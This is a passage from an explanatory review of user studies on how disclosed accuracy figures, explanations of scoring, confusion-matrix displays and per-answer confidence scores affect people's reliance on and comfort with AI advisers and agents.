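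The researchers set out the reasoning in a simple model. Let *p*ᵢ be how often a person thinks their own guess is right, *p*ₑ how often they expect the AI to be right, and *p*ₐ the AI's actual accuracy. The person should follow the AI:

Without disclosure, if *p*ₑ > *p*ᵢ

With disclosure, if *p*ₐ > *p*ᵢ

Disclosing an agent's accuracy reverses a user's decision about relying on it only if the user's own accuracy (*p*ᵢ) lies between the accuracy they expected of the agent (*p*ₑ) and the agent's stated accuracy (*p*ₐ). Participants expected 60%, so they learned nothing new from a figure of 60%. A figure of 20% or 40% was lower than they expected, which gave some of them a reason to keep their own guess.

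The model also helps explain why disclosure did so little for users of the best adviser. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had always followed it, but those who knew its accuracy were right only 46.2% of the time. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only about 37% of those guesses were right. The adviser therefore seemed no better than they were, because they knew its accuracy but not their own.

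The pathologists who worked with Cai and colleagues had the same difficulty, since they didn't know their own error rates. Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions themselves before they use a model, so that they can assess how good they are at the task. In the speed-dating experiment, people followed the model more after they saw their own score beside the model's.

Participants also sometimes relied on the worst adviser even when they were told its accuracy. That AI was right 20% of the time, while a random guess among the three contestants would be right a third of the time. Participants who knew this had no reason to switch to an answer just because the AI had given it, but they still switched on 13.6% of transcripts.

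The experiment was a favourable test of disclosure in one respect, because the figure was the AI's score on the same five transcripts the participant was judging. A developer cannot normally know how well an agent will do on a particular user's next five tasks.

### True and false figures for the same model

A low figure does not always make people more cautious. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the same kind of task that Schemmer and colleagues later used. Participants working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. In each version of the experiment, 80 people judged 20 reviews and received a bonus for each correct answer.

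Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and others also read that the model was about 87% accurate. In other versions, the researchers gave false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50% while keeping the predictions the same.

| Stated accuracy | Predictions followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 50% (false) | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60% (false) | 76.9% | 72.7% |
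| 70% (false) | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |

The participants followed the model more often when told it was right half the time than when given no accuracy figure, even though random guessing would do as well in a task with two possible answers. Giving any figure increased how often they followed the model by at least ten percentage points, while raising the figure from 50% to 87% added only about five.

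Lai and Tan connect this with earlier research showing that people, including doctors, have trouble acting on numbers. Another possibility is that a precise figure makes a system look well tested, whatever the figure is. The study offers some support for this, because people also followed the model more often (73.4% of the time) when it highlighted randomly chosen words in the review. The wording also mattered, since participants followed the model 66.8% of the time, about as often as with no figure, when the researchers added that 50% meant it was right 5 out of 10 times.

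This may be one reason the low figures worked better for Bhattacharya and colleagues, who gave participants the percentage and also told them that the AI had been right about "one of the five sets". Their lowest figure was also below chance and described the cases in front of the participant.

### How much of the improvement was better judgement

Lai and Tan also separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, which shows how stating its true accuracy of 87% affected reliance.

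| | No figure | 87% stated |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 65.1% | 81.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed (over-reliance) | 60.0% | 69.8% |
| Right predictions rejected (under-reliance) | 34.9% | 18.9% |

For every 100 reviews, people accepted about 14 more right predictions, which reduced under-reliance, and about one more wrong prediction, which increased over-reliance. This is a net benefit if both kinds of error are equally harmful, but it would be a net harm if accepting a wrong prediction were more than about 11 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be in a medical diagnosis.

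The formula from Schoeffer and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from better judgement. If people had followed the model just as often as they did, but at random, they would have been right 60.7% of the time without the figure and 71.9% with it. They were actually right 61.9% of the time without it and 74.6% with it. So about 11 of the 12.7 percentage points gained from seeing the figure came from following the model more often, and only one or two came from choosing better when to follow it.

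The accuracy figure mainly reduced what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Participants had been following a good model too rarely, and the figure helped correct that. Even so, they would have been right 87% of the time if they had accepted every prediction.

### When the figure does not fit the user's tasks

A true figure can mislead people if their tasks differ from the ones the developer tested. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) created such a mismatch in an experiment with 175 adults. Participants told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, or judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. The models had scored between 72% and 93% on test images of each kind, but the researchers chose the questions so that half of the models' recommendations were wrong.

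For some questions, participants could watch four short videos about the model, and for others they had to. The videos covered its design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of question and its output for the image at hand. When people watched the accuracy video for a question, they followed the model significantly more often, both when it was right and when it made an ordinary mistake. The accuracy given in the video did not correlate with how often people followed the model.

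This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of accuracy figures. Many participants saw the accuracy video along with the other three, and some chose whether to watch it, so its separate effect is uncertain. But none of the four kinds of information improved people's answers when the model was wrong.

People judged the crowd photographs correctly 72% of the time without the model's recommendations and about 63% of the time with them. When they had recommendations, they were right on 90% of the questions where the model was right and 35% of those where it was wrong. Participants with strong knowledge of mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most, but they still followed many of them.

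Suresh and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their answers, and they note that people who use such systems in practice rarely get immediate feedback. The speed-dating experiments suggest that feedback can partly correct a misleading figure, but those participants received a reliable score after 20 tasks. Even 20 tasks is a small sample. If a model is right 90% of the time, about 13% of users will see it score 80% or less on their first 20 tasks, and some might wrongly conclude that the published figure was too high.

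People who have to judge a system's accuracy from memory may do worse than people who are told it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to systems whose accuracy never changed. Participants thought the system was getting worse when it identified objects in images, and getting better when it identified the topics of texts.

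In the image task, some people corrected the system by adjusting the boxes it had drawn around objects, while others only marked its answers as right or wrong. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. This is a possible drawback of letting users correct an agent, because fixing mistakes may make them more memorable than the successes. A running score based on the user's own tasks, like the one in the MovieLens study, could be a steadier guide than the user's impressions.

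An accuracy figure that is too low may also mislead people for longer than one that is too high. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people a system that was right 75% of the time, told each of them it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, and had them use it over several days. People who had heard 90% judged its reliability about correctly after the first day, but those who had heard 60% continued to underestimate it. The stated figure made little difference to how much people used the system. A misleading figure can therefore distort people's beliefs about an agent more than it changes their behaviour.

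A misleading figure harms the traveller only if it changes what she does. Suppose an agent's developer truthfully reports a 98% success rate on simple return trips, but the agent succeeds on only 80% of the complicated trips she takes. With the costs used earlier, she would stop checking and pay an average of 60 dollars a trip instead of the 18 dollars that checking would have cost. If the developer had reported 90%, the figure would still have been too high for her trips, but she would have kept checking and lost nothing.

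### When a figure corrects reliance

The model Bhattacharya and colleagues used can show when a published figure helps. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no tasks and knows it. She follows an agent on every task if she thinks it is more accurate than she is, and otherwise ignores it.

| Accuracy she expects | Published accuracy | Agent's accuracy on her tasks | Her score without the figure | Her score with the figure |
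|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The figure helps her when it corrects a belief that was leading her to the wrong choice, as in the first two rows. In the third row, she learns that the agent is better than she thought, but she was already following it, so her choice doesn't change. In the last row, the figure is accurate for the developer's tests but not for her tasks, and she gives up a better method for a worse one because of it.

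Real users are less consistent than this woman. Many overestimate their own accuracy, and if she believed she was right 95% of the time, none of these figures would persuade her to follow the agent. Participants in Lai and Tan's study followed a model more after reading that it was no better than chance, which this account of reliance cannot explain.

Even a perfectly consistent user who relies on a single accuracy figure in this way can't score higher than the better of herself and the agent. To outperform both, she would need some sign of which answers to doubt, such as a reliable confidence score for each one.

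## Whether explaining how a score is computed increases comfort

Knowing how a developer computed a booking agent's success rate can help a traveller judge whether the rate applies to her trips. Any explanation, whatever its content, might also make her feel better about the agent. Most experiments on this question have tested explanations of scores that a computer program gave to people, such as grades, so only some of their findings apply to scores for agents.

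### Grades in an online course

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) begins with an episode in a university class. Students complained that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor calmed them by promising to adjust the grades statistically, but they became upset again when the instructor announced both the original and adjusted grades.

Kizilcec looked for the same pattern in an online course where students graded one another's essays. The software combined the classmates' grades and corrected for how harshly and how reliably each one graded. Suppose three classmates give an essay 14, 15 and 10 points, and the third usually grades three points too low. The software might count the 10 as a 13, which raises the average from 13 to 14. Kizilcec cites earlier research in which such corrections made peer grades about 30% more accurate.

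The experiment randomly assigned 103 students to see one of three versions of their grade. The first presented it simply as the grade their peers had given them. The second explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their classmates' bias and accuracy. The third also showed the individual grades and how the software had adjusted them. Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

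The students had also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Kizilcec treated a student's expectations as violated if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

| What students saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
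| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no overall effect on trust (*p* = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether students were disappointed (*p* = 0.035). Disappointed students trusted the system significantly less than the others when they saw only the grade or when they saw everything, but the two groups trusted it equally with the explanation alone. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not vary reliably between versions.

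Kizilcec suggests two reasons why the individual grades undid the benefit of the explanation. The grades may have confused students, who reported understanding the system less well in the third version than in the second. Or they may have drawn attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the bad result. The ratings of understanding can't show which reason is right, because disappointed students may have protected their pride by deciding that the system made no sense.

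The evidence for this often-cited result is thin. The reported effect sizes imply that only about 20 disappointed students saw the first version and about 15 saw the third. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and other students within each version, but reports no test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72. The gap narrowed partly because the other students reported lower trust, although that difference could be due to chance.

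The explanation's effect is also hard to interpret. It described the adjustment as a correction for harsh graders, so it reassured students as well as informing them. It also mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students could have assessed. One of the four questions in the trust score asked about understanding, so an explanation could raise the score without making anyone trust the grade more. All the results are self-reported. Kizilcec did not check whether students' trust matched the accuracy of their grades, so some students may have felt reassured about grades that were wrong.

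### Seeing the rule and changing the result

Another experiment, reported in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), looked at the difference between explaining a rule and showing its results. In 23 groups, 71 people divided snacks and drinks that they could take home. Participants stated how much they valued each item, and an algorithm on the website Spliddit decided who got what. They rated the fairness of the outcome after learning it, and again after seeing an explanation of the algorithm's rules, followed by a table of everyone's preferences and items. They rated it a third time after a chance to change the allocation, first alone and then in a group discussion.

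In interviews, participants said that the rules alone did not make them trust the algorithm or see its results as fair. The table affected their views much more, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. One participant had felt bad for someone who received two items she didn't want herself, until she saw how much he wanted them. Others had been content with their share, then discovered it was worth much less than everyone else's.

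Some participants found out only from the table that they disagreed with the rule. The algorithm looked for the allocation with the highest product of everyone's gains. If three people could receive items worth 50 points each, or items worth 40, 60 and 60, it would choose the second option, because 40 × 60 × 60 is 144,000 and 50 × 50 × 50 is 125,000. One participant had no objection to the rule when he first read it, but after he saw how uneven the results could be, he said he would have preferred a smaller range.

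The chance to change the outcome had a more consistent effect. Only 22% of the groups changed the allocation, but every group considered it fair after being free to change it. Many participants tried other allocations and concluded that none was better.

The experiment can't separate these influences cleanly. Lee and colleagues did not survey participants between the rules and the table, so the finding about the rules comes from the interviews. Every group also went through the stages in the same order. When participants had the chance to change the allocation, they also discussed it with each other, and they valued the discussion in its own right because they could hear why others wanted an item.

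The figures in the table also had the side effect of making it hard for eleven participants to depart from the algorithm's totals. In one group, someone was happy to give an item to a person who wanted it more, but the group left the allocation unchanged after another member pointed out that the giver's total would drop.

### Stress and honesty in job interviews

Raees and Papangelis defined comfort partly as a lack of stress. Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues measured stress directly in *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of job interviews in which applicants record their answers on video and an AI evaluates them. An explanation might calm applicants, but it might also help them work out how to deceive the system.

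In the first main experiment of *From Opacity to Transparency*, 466 people took part in a simulated interview for a management job. One group was told only that a person would evaluate them, and another only that an AI would. A third group was told that an AI would evaluate them and also read what it would assess, how and why. Without this explanation, people facing the AI were more stressed than those facing a human evaluator. They also admitted to more deception, such as inventing achievements, and made less effort to present their real skills. With the explanation, they did not differ measurably from the human-evaluated group on any of these measures.

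The explanation therefore reduced opportunistic behaviour, though there was little of it either way. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with admissions of deception averaged about 2.05 without the explanation and 1.51 with it.

The researchers found the same pattern among 398 people who applied for a real two-hour writing job that paid $50. Applicants admitted to more deception when they were not told how the AI would judge them. Outside evaluators, who compared each interview with a writing sample from the same person, also saw more exaggeration in those interviews. Explaining how a human evaluator would judge the interview made no difference to stress or deception, perhaps because applicants already have some idea of what a human interviewer looks for.

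Another 160 people read a fuller explanation, which added that the AI used hundreds of interviews as a baseline and scored communication skills, body language and personality. Their stress and honesty were about the same as those of people who read the shorter version. This is consistent with Kizilcec's result, because the extra information was about the procedure and the applicants had not yet received a disappointing score.

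The explanation did not make the AI a better judge, so an applicant could feel at ease with the system without having good reason to trust it. The interview platform gave applicants an "affinity" score, which it describes as a measure of traits such as trustworthiness and cooperation. The score averaged 61.4 out of 100 for people who faced the unexplained AI, the group that admitted the most deception, and 56.8 for those who read the explanation. In a later experiment in *From Opacity to Transparency*, human evaluators who saw AI scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores did not separate honest applicants from deceptive ones.

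### Scores that change what people do

A score can also influence the behaviour it predicts. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, asked 566 people to play the borrower in an investment game. An investor could hand over 10 units of money, which the researchers tripled, and the borrower then decided how much of the 30 units to return. A machine-learning model used questionnaire answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10. It was right 63% of the time on test data.

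Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Another group learned that the investor had seen the model's prediction. Before finding out what it was, they said how much they would return under each possible prediction. They returned 13.45 units if the model had predicted more than 10 and 9.13 if it had predicted 10 or less, so a pessimistic prediction turned the average investment from a gain into a loss.

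The predictions had most of their effect when they were wrong. Borrowers whose questionnaire answers marked them as people who return favours repaid 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when the model had wrongly classed them as selfish. Bauer and Gill think borrowers took the score as a hint about what was normal. A borrower could also reason that an investor who ignored a bad score did not expect much back. When borrowers knew the investor had not seen the pessimistic prediction, they repaid more (10.45 units).

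This experiment tested disclosing a score rather than explaining it. Borrowers who received predictions also read about how the model worked, but the researchers did not compare them with borrowers who received predictions without that description.

### What applies to scores for agents

Unlike these students, applicants and borrowers, a traveller who reads a booking agent's success rate is not being scored herself, so she has no grade to resent. The reduction in stress is most relevant to systems that evaluate the people who use them, such as a bank's credit-scoring software. The self-fulfilling predictions don't carry over either, since an agent will not book worse trips because a traveller has read that it often fails.

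If a developer advertises a 98% success rate and the agent then books the wrong week, the disappointed traveller has good reason to ask what the 98% meant. Kizilcec's results suggest that an explanation would matter more to her then than when she installed the agent. It might also restore more trust than the agent deserves, as it did for some of Dzindolet and colleagues' students.

The food-sharing experiment suggests that developers could help people judge a metric by showing them graded examples. Few people would object to a rule that a test booking counts as a success if it meets the traveller's request, but they might if they saw that one success included a nine-hour overnight wait in an airport. Seeing a handful of graded test bookings would let travellers discover such disagreements. It might also make them less comfortable, which would be justified if they would have counted that trip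 as a failure.

Explaining a score might also lead users to blame themselves for the agent's mistakes. Twelve participants in the food-sharing experiment concluded that any unfairness was the fault of the people who had entered their preferences, not the algorithm. Similarly, a user who is told that an agent's score covers only clearly worded requests might blame her own wording when a trip goes wrong, even if the agent misread a date.

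People may also feel reassured by an explanation they never read. Most users probably wouldn't look for such details, given how low Drozdal and colleagues' students ranked data splitting. *From Opacity to Transparency* cites work by Ostinelli and colleagues (2025), who found that just knowing an explanation was available gave people an illusion of understanding an algorithm and led them to trust its recommendations without good reason. A link labelled "How we test our agent" could have this effect on travellers who never click on it.

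### Whether people can read the results

An explanation can inform people only if they understand it. For a program that sorts things into two classes, developers often use a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer. Suppose a booking agent checks 1,000 holiday-home listings, of which 50 are fake, and warns the traveller about those it suspects.

| | Agent gives a warning | Agent gives no warning |
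|---|---|---|
| Fake listing | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Genuine listing | 60 (false positives) | 890 (true negatives) |

The agent is right about 930 of the 1,000 listings, so its accuracy is 93%. An agent that never gave a warning would be right about 950, or 95%, but would catch no fakes. The table shows this, but a single accuracy figure does not. The table also gives a traveller the numbers she needs to act on a particular result. The chance that a listing is fake is 40 out of 100 if she sees a warning and 10 out of 900, or about 1%, if she doesn't.

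Many people would struggle to extract these figures. For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020), Shen, Jin and colleagues first surveyed 102 people about a standard confusion matrix, and 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive". People also confused the total number of positive predictions with the number of correct ones, and about half were unsure which way to read the table.

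The researchers then tested several table and chart designs on 483 people who had never come across a confusion matrix. The designs described a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Participants answered 11 questions, ranging from finding a number in the table to working out how likely the program was to mislabel a new defendant.

| Display | Correct answers (of 11) | Rating of how easy it was to understand (1 to 7) |
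|---|---|---|
| Standard confusion matrix | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Same table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended" made a large difference to both scores. The flow chart, which showed how defendants in one category ended up in another, led to significantly more correct answers than the table with plain labels. But people did not find it easier to understand. Their average rating was slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Shen and colleagues suspect that participants were not used to the format. A developer who asked users which design felt easier could therefore choose the one they understood less well.

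The hardest questions were also the most relevant to reliance, because participants had to predict what the program would do with a new case. They answered an average of 1.27 out of three correctly with the standard table, 1.74 with plain labels, and about 2.07 with the flow chart. The experiment did not test whether participants would make better decisions with the program's help.

Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, developed a simplified chart of a program's errors. They compared it with confusion matrices and a more technical kind of graph in a study of people with three levels of expertise. They point out that designers usually create such displays for experts who want to improve a program, while people who only use it have different questions, such as what consequences its mistakes will have.

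### Explaining an accuracy figure with an analogy

An analogy can also make an accuracy figure meaningful, for example by comparing an agent that is right 80% of the time with a weather forecast that is right on four days out of five. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used such analogies in a study of loan decisions. Participants could see an AI's stated accuracy and an analogy explaining it. They judged applications before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the study measured reliance, which neither Kizilcec nor Shen and colleagues did.

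An analogy explains how large a number is but not how the developer measured it. Someone who understands that 80% means four loans out of five still doesn't know whether the developer tested the AI on small personal loans or business loans, or how long they waited before counting a loan as repaid.

The evidence that analogies improve decisions is also weak. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) studied analogies as explanations for people without technical training who made decisions with an AI's help. Their measurements did not confirm the benefits they had predicted, although participants' comments suggested that good analogies could be useful.

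### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly varied whether people saw how a developer had computed an agent's score and then measured how they relied on the agent. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run if the explanation contained something participants could use.

A study could ask participants to choose between two itineraries for each of 40 trips, where only one itinerary meets the traveller's request. They would first choose by themselves, then see the agent's choice and make a final decision, with a bonus for each correct answer. Twenty trips would be simple return journeys, and the agent would be right on 19 of them. The other 20 would have several stops, and the agent would be right on only ten. The developer's published accuracy would be 95%, a true figure, but one based only on tests of simple trips.

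The researchers would assign participants to one of five groups at random:

| What participants see | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| No accuracy figure | How people rely on the agent without any help |
| The 95% figure | The effect of the figure alone |
| The figure and how the developer computed it, including the kind of trips it tested | The effect of a useful explanation |
| The figure and an equally long text about how carefully the graders worked | The effect of reassurance |
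| The figure and a link to the useful explanation | Whether people read it, and whether the link alone reassures them |

Suppose a participant working alone would be right on 15 of the 20 trips of each kind. She would get 30 of the 40 right by ignoring the agent, 29 by always following it, and 34 by following it only on the simple trips. The useful explanation would give her a reason to follow it only on those trips, whereas the 95% figure alone might persuade her to follow it on every trip. Participants would need to do some practice trips and see their results before the main task, because people often overestimate their own accuracy.

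The researchers would measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately for simple trips and for trips with several stops. They could count only the trips where the participant and the agent disagreed at first, as in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how an inflated view of one's own competence can hinder appropriate reliance. A useful explanation should lower over-reliance on trips with several stops without raising under-reliance on simple ones. If the explanation only reassured people, they would follow the agent more on both kinds of trip, as would those who read about the careful graders.

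The researchers should also ask participants how comfortable they are depending on the agent, once before the first trip and again halfway through. Everyone should see the agent make the same mistake before the second question, because Kizilcec found an effect only among people whose expectations had been disappointed.

The experiment would not have to be very large. If the share of wrong advice that people accept has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. That makes about 500 people in all, close to the number Shen and colleagues recruited.

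An explanation could easily make users less comfortable with an agent while helping them rely on it better. Participants who learn that the developer tested only simple trips may feel less comfortable than those who see only the 95% score, yet choose the right itinerary more often. In a study that measured only comfort, that explanation would appear to have failed.

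## Whether confidence in each answer helps more than an average score

From an average score, users can work out how much to rely on an agent, but not when. Suppose an agent answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its user answers 70% correctly. Their errors are independent, so the agent is no more likely to fail on the questions that the user gets wrong. On average, 100 questions would turn out like this:

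| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 56 | 14 |
| User wrong | 24 | 6 |

The user and the agent disagree on 38 questions, and the agent is right on 24 of them. A user who knows only the averages should therefore follow the agent every time, which gives her 80 correct answers. If she always knew which of them was right, she would get 94, because both are wrong on only six. A confidence score for each answer might help her get some of those 14 additional questions right.

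### What a well-calibrated score can add

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would rarely give users the whole gain. Suppose the agent is 95% confident on half of the questions and 65% confident on the other half, and is right exactly that often. The table shows the highest accuracy three users could reach by choosing, at each confidence level, whether to follow the agent's answer or their own. Without the agent, all three are right 70% of the time overall.

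| User's accuracy when the agent is 95% confident | User's accuracy when the agent is 65% confident | Best policy | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Follow the agent only when it is 95% confident | 82.5% |
| 85% | 55% | Always follow the agent | 80% |
| 55% | 85% | Follow the agent only when it is 95% confident | 90% |

The confidence scores add ten points for the user who does best on the questions the agent often gets wrong. They don't help the user who struggles with the same questions as the agent, because she has no better answer when its confidence is low.

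Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) encountered this problem in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 participants to predict whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants first practised on 20 cases with feedback. For each of the next 40 cases, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's actual success rate.

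People who saw no confidence scores followed the model about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw the scores followed it significantly more often than that group when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. The pattern held even for participants who couldn't see the model's prediction when deciding whether to hand it a case.

This is how users should respond to a confidence score, but it did not make their final answers measurably more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate than participants at every level of confidence, so their own answers were no improvement when its confidence was low, and they usually agreed with it already when its confidence was high. Zhang and colleagues had tried to give half of the participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model,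 but it was almost as accurate without this fact (83% compared with 84%).

In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how each fact had influenced the model's prediction, instead of a confidence score. They followed the model about as often when it was likely to be wrong as when it was likely to be right. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, although confidence scores did significantly increase how often people followed the model in a comparison between groups of the same size (*p* = 0.011).

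### Confidence scores beside accuracy figures

A developer might show confidence scores alongside a published success rate, and users will also form their own impression of the agent. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied all three kinds of information in an experiment with 1,224 people, using the speed-dating task from the earlier research on stated accuracy. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and participants later learned that it had scored 55% or 95% on their first 20 tasks. Its confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%.

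The table gives the size of each difference over the next 20 tasks as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| | Belief that the model's answers were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
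| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people believe the model's answers were more likely to be right, but did not make them follow those answers more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. Participants may also have used the confidence score as a starting point when they stated their belief, since both were numbers between 0 and 1.

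This result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants saw scores from 50% to 100% and could use them to tell strong predictions from weak ones. Each participant in the speed-dating experiment saw only high scores or only low ones. The experiment therefore tested whether people follow a generally confident model more often, and participants had good reason not to. One model was at least 80% confident in every answer but right on only 55% of the first 20 tasks. For three of the four models, the correlation between confidence and correctness across the 40 tasks was not statistically significant.

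### When confidence scores are too high or too low

Users can make good use of a confidence score only if it is accurate or they can correct for its errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice inaccurate scores. Participants guessed whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers called the AI well calibrated if its average confidence was 70%. The usual standard is stricter and requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence.

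After ten practice photographs without feedback, 126 participants said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one were right, fewer than the third expected from guessing at random. Most thought the AI was well calibrated.

Before the practice round of a second experiment, another 126 people read whether their AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate. They also learned whether each of their practice answers was correct and how accurate the AI had been overall. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI afterwards described its confidence correctly. All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

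| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 16.7% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 27.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 26.8% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 19.7% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 27.3% | 12.5 points |
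| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 19.6% | 8.0 points |

(The switching rates appear to include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI, which makes them look low.)

When people got no warning or feedback, the overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident AI led them to pass up right ones. In both cases, the AI's help raised their accuracy by about five points less than it did with accurate scores, even though its answers were equally good. People were right about 65% of the time working alone and roughly 77% of the time with accurate scores, compared with 70% for the AI. The scores may not explain all of that improvement, because no group saw the AI's answers without them.

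Given the warning and feedback, people with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not improve measurably. They seem to have concluded that the AI itself was worse, when they could have lowered each confidence score by about ten points and continued to use it.

Their comfort probably fell too. Li, Yang and colleagues measured trust in the AI's predictions with three statements, including "I am comfortable adopting the AI's predictions." The overconfident AI averaged 5.2 out of 7 without the warning and feedback and 4.4 with them. Without them, people rated the overconfident, underconfident and well-calibrated AIs similarly, so a developer who asked only whether users felt comfortable would not have discovered that some of the confidence scores were harming users' decisions.

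### Probabilities compared with explanations

A developer with limited screen space may have to choose between showing a confidence score and showing an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two in studies of students with science and engineering backgrounds. In one study, 100 students each solved ten puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a visual pattern. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answers, six of them right and four wrong. One of those four groups saw only the answers. The others also saw an explanation written by a language model, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

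The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. Each group had 20 students. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 wrong answers (37.5%), compared with 13 of 80 (16.2%) for those who saw the written explanations. The difference across the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

The display might explain some of this difference, since students who doubted the AI's first choice could see which answer it rated next most likely. But the groups also used different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with written explanations, and a specialised puzzle-solving model produced those with probabilities, so wrong answers may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other.

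Students who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the right answers than those who saw explanations (75.8% compared with 84.2%), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, they solved 60.5% of the puzzles, and would have solved 60% by accepting every answer from the AI.

The students could apparently have done better by making fuller use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that took the AI's answer whenever its most likely option was far enough ahead of the second, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, but the researchers worked it out afterwards from the same students' answers, so it needs testing on new people.

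The results were very different when another 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| What students saw on the LSAT questions | Right AI answers accepted | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
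| Answer and explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations led to significantly more correct answers than any other display. Cohen and colleagues point out that people can follow a verbal argument more easily when the problem is also verbal. The probabilities were also less useful here, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A user who sees 98% beside a wrong answer has little reason to check it, but might notice a gap in the model's explanation.

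An explanation can also raise people's confidence without improving their answers. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose significantly only after they saw the explanation.

### How a miscalibrated AI can improve people's own judgement

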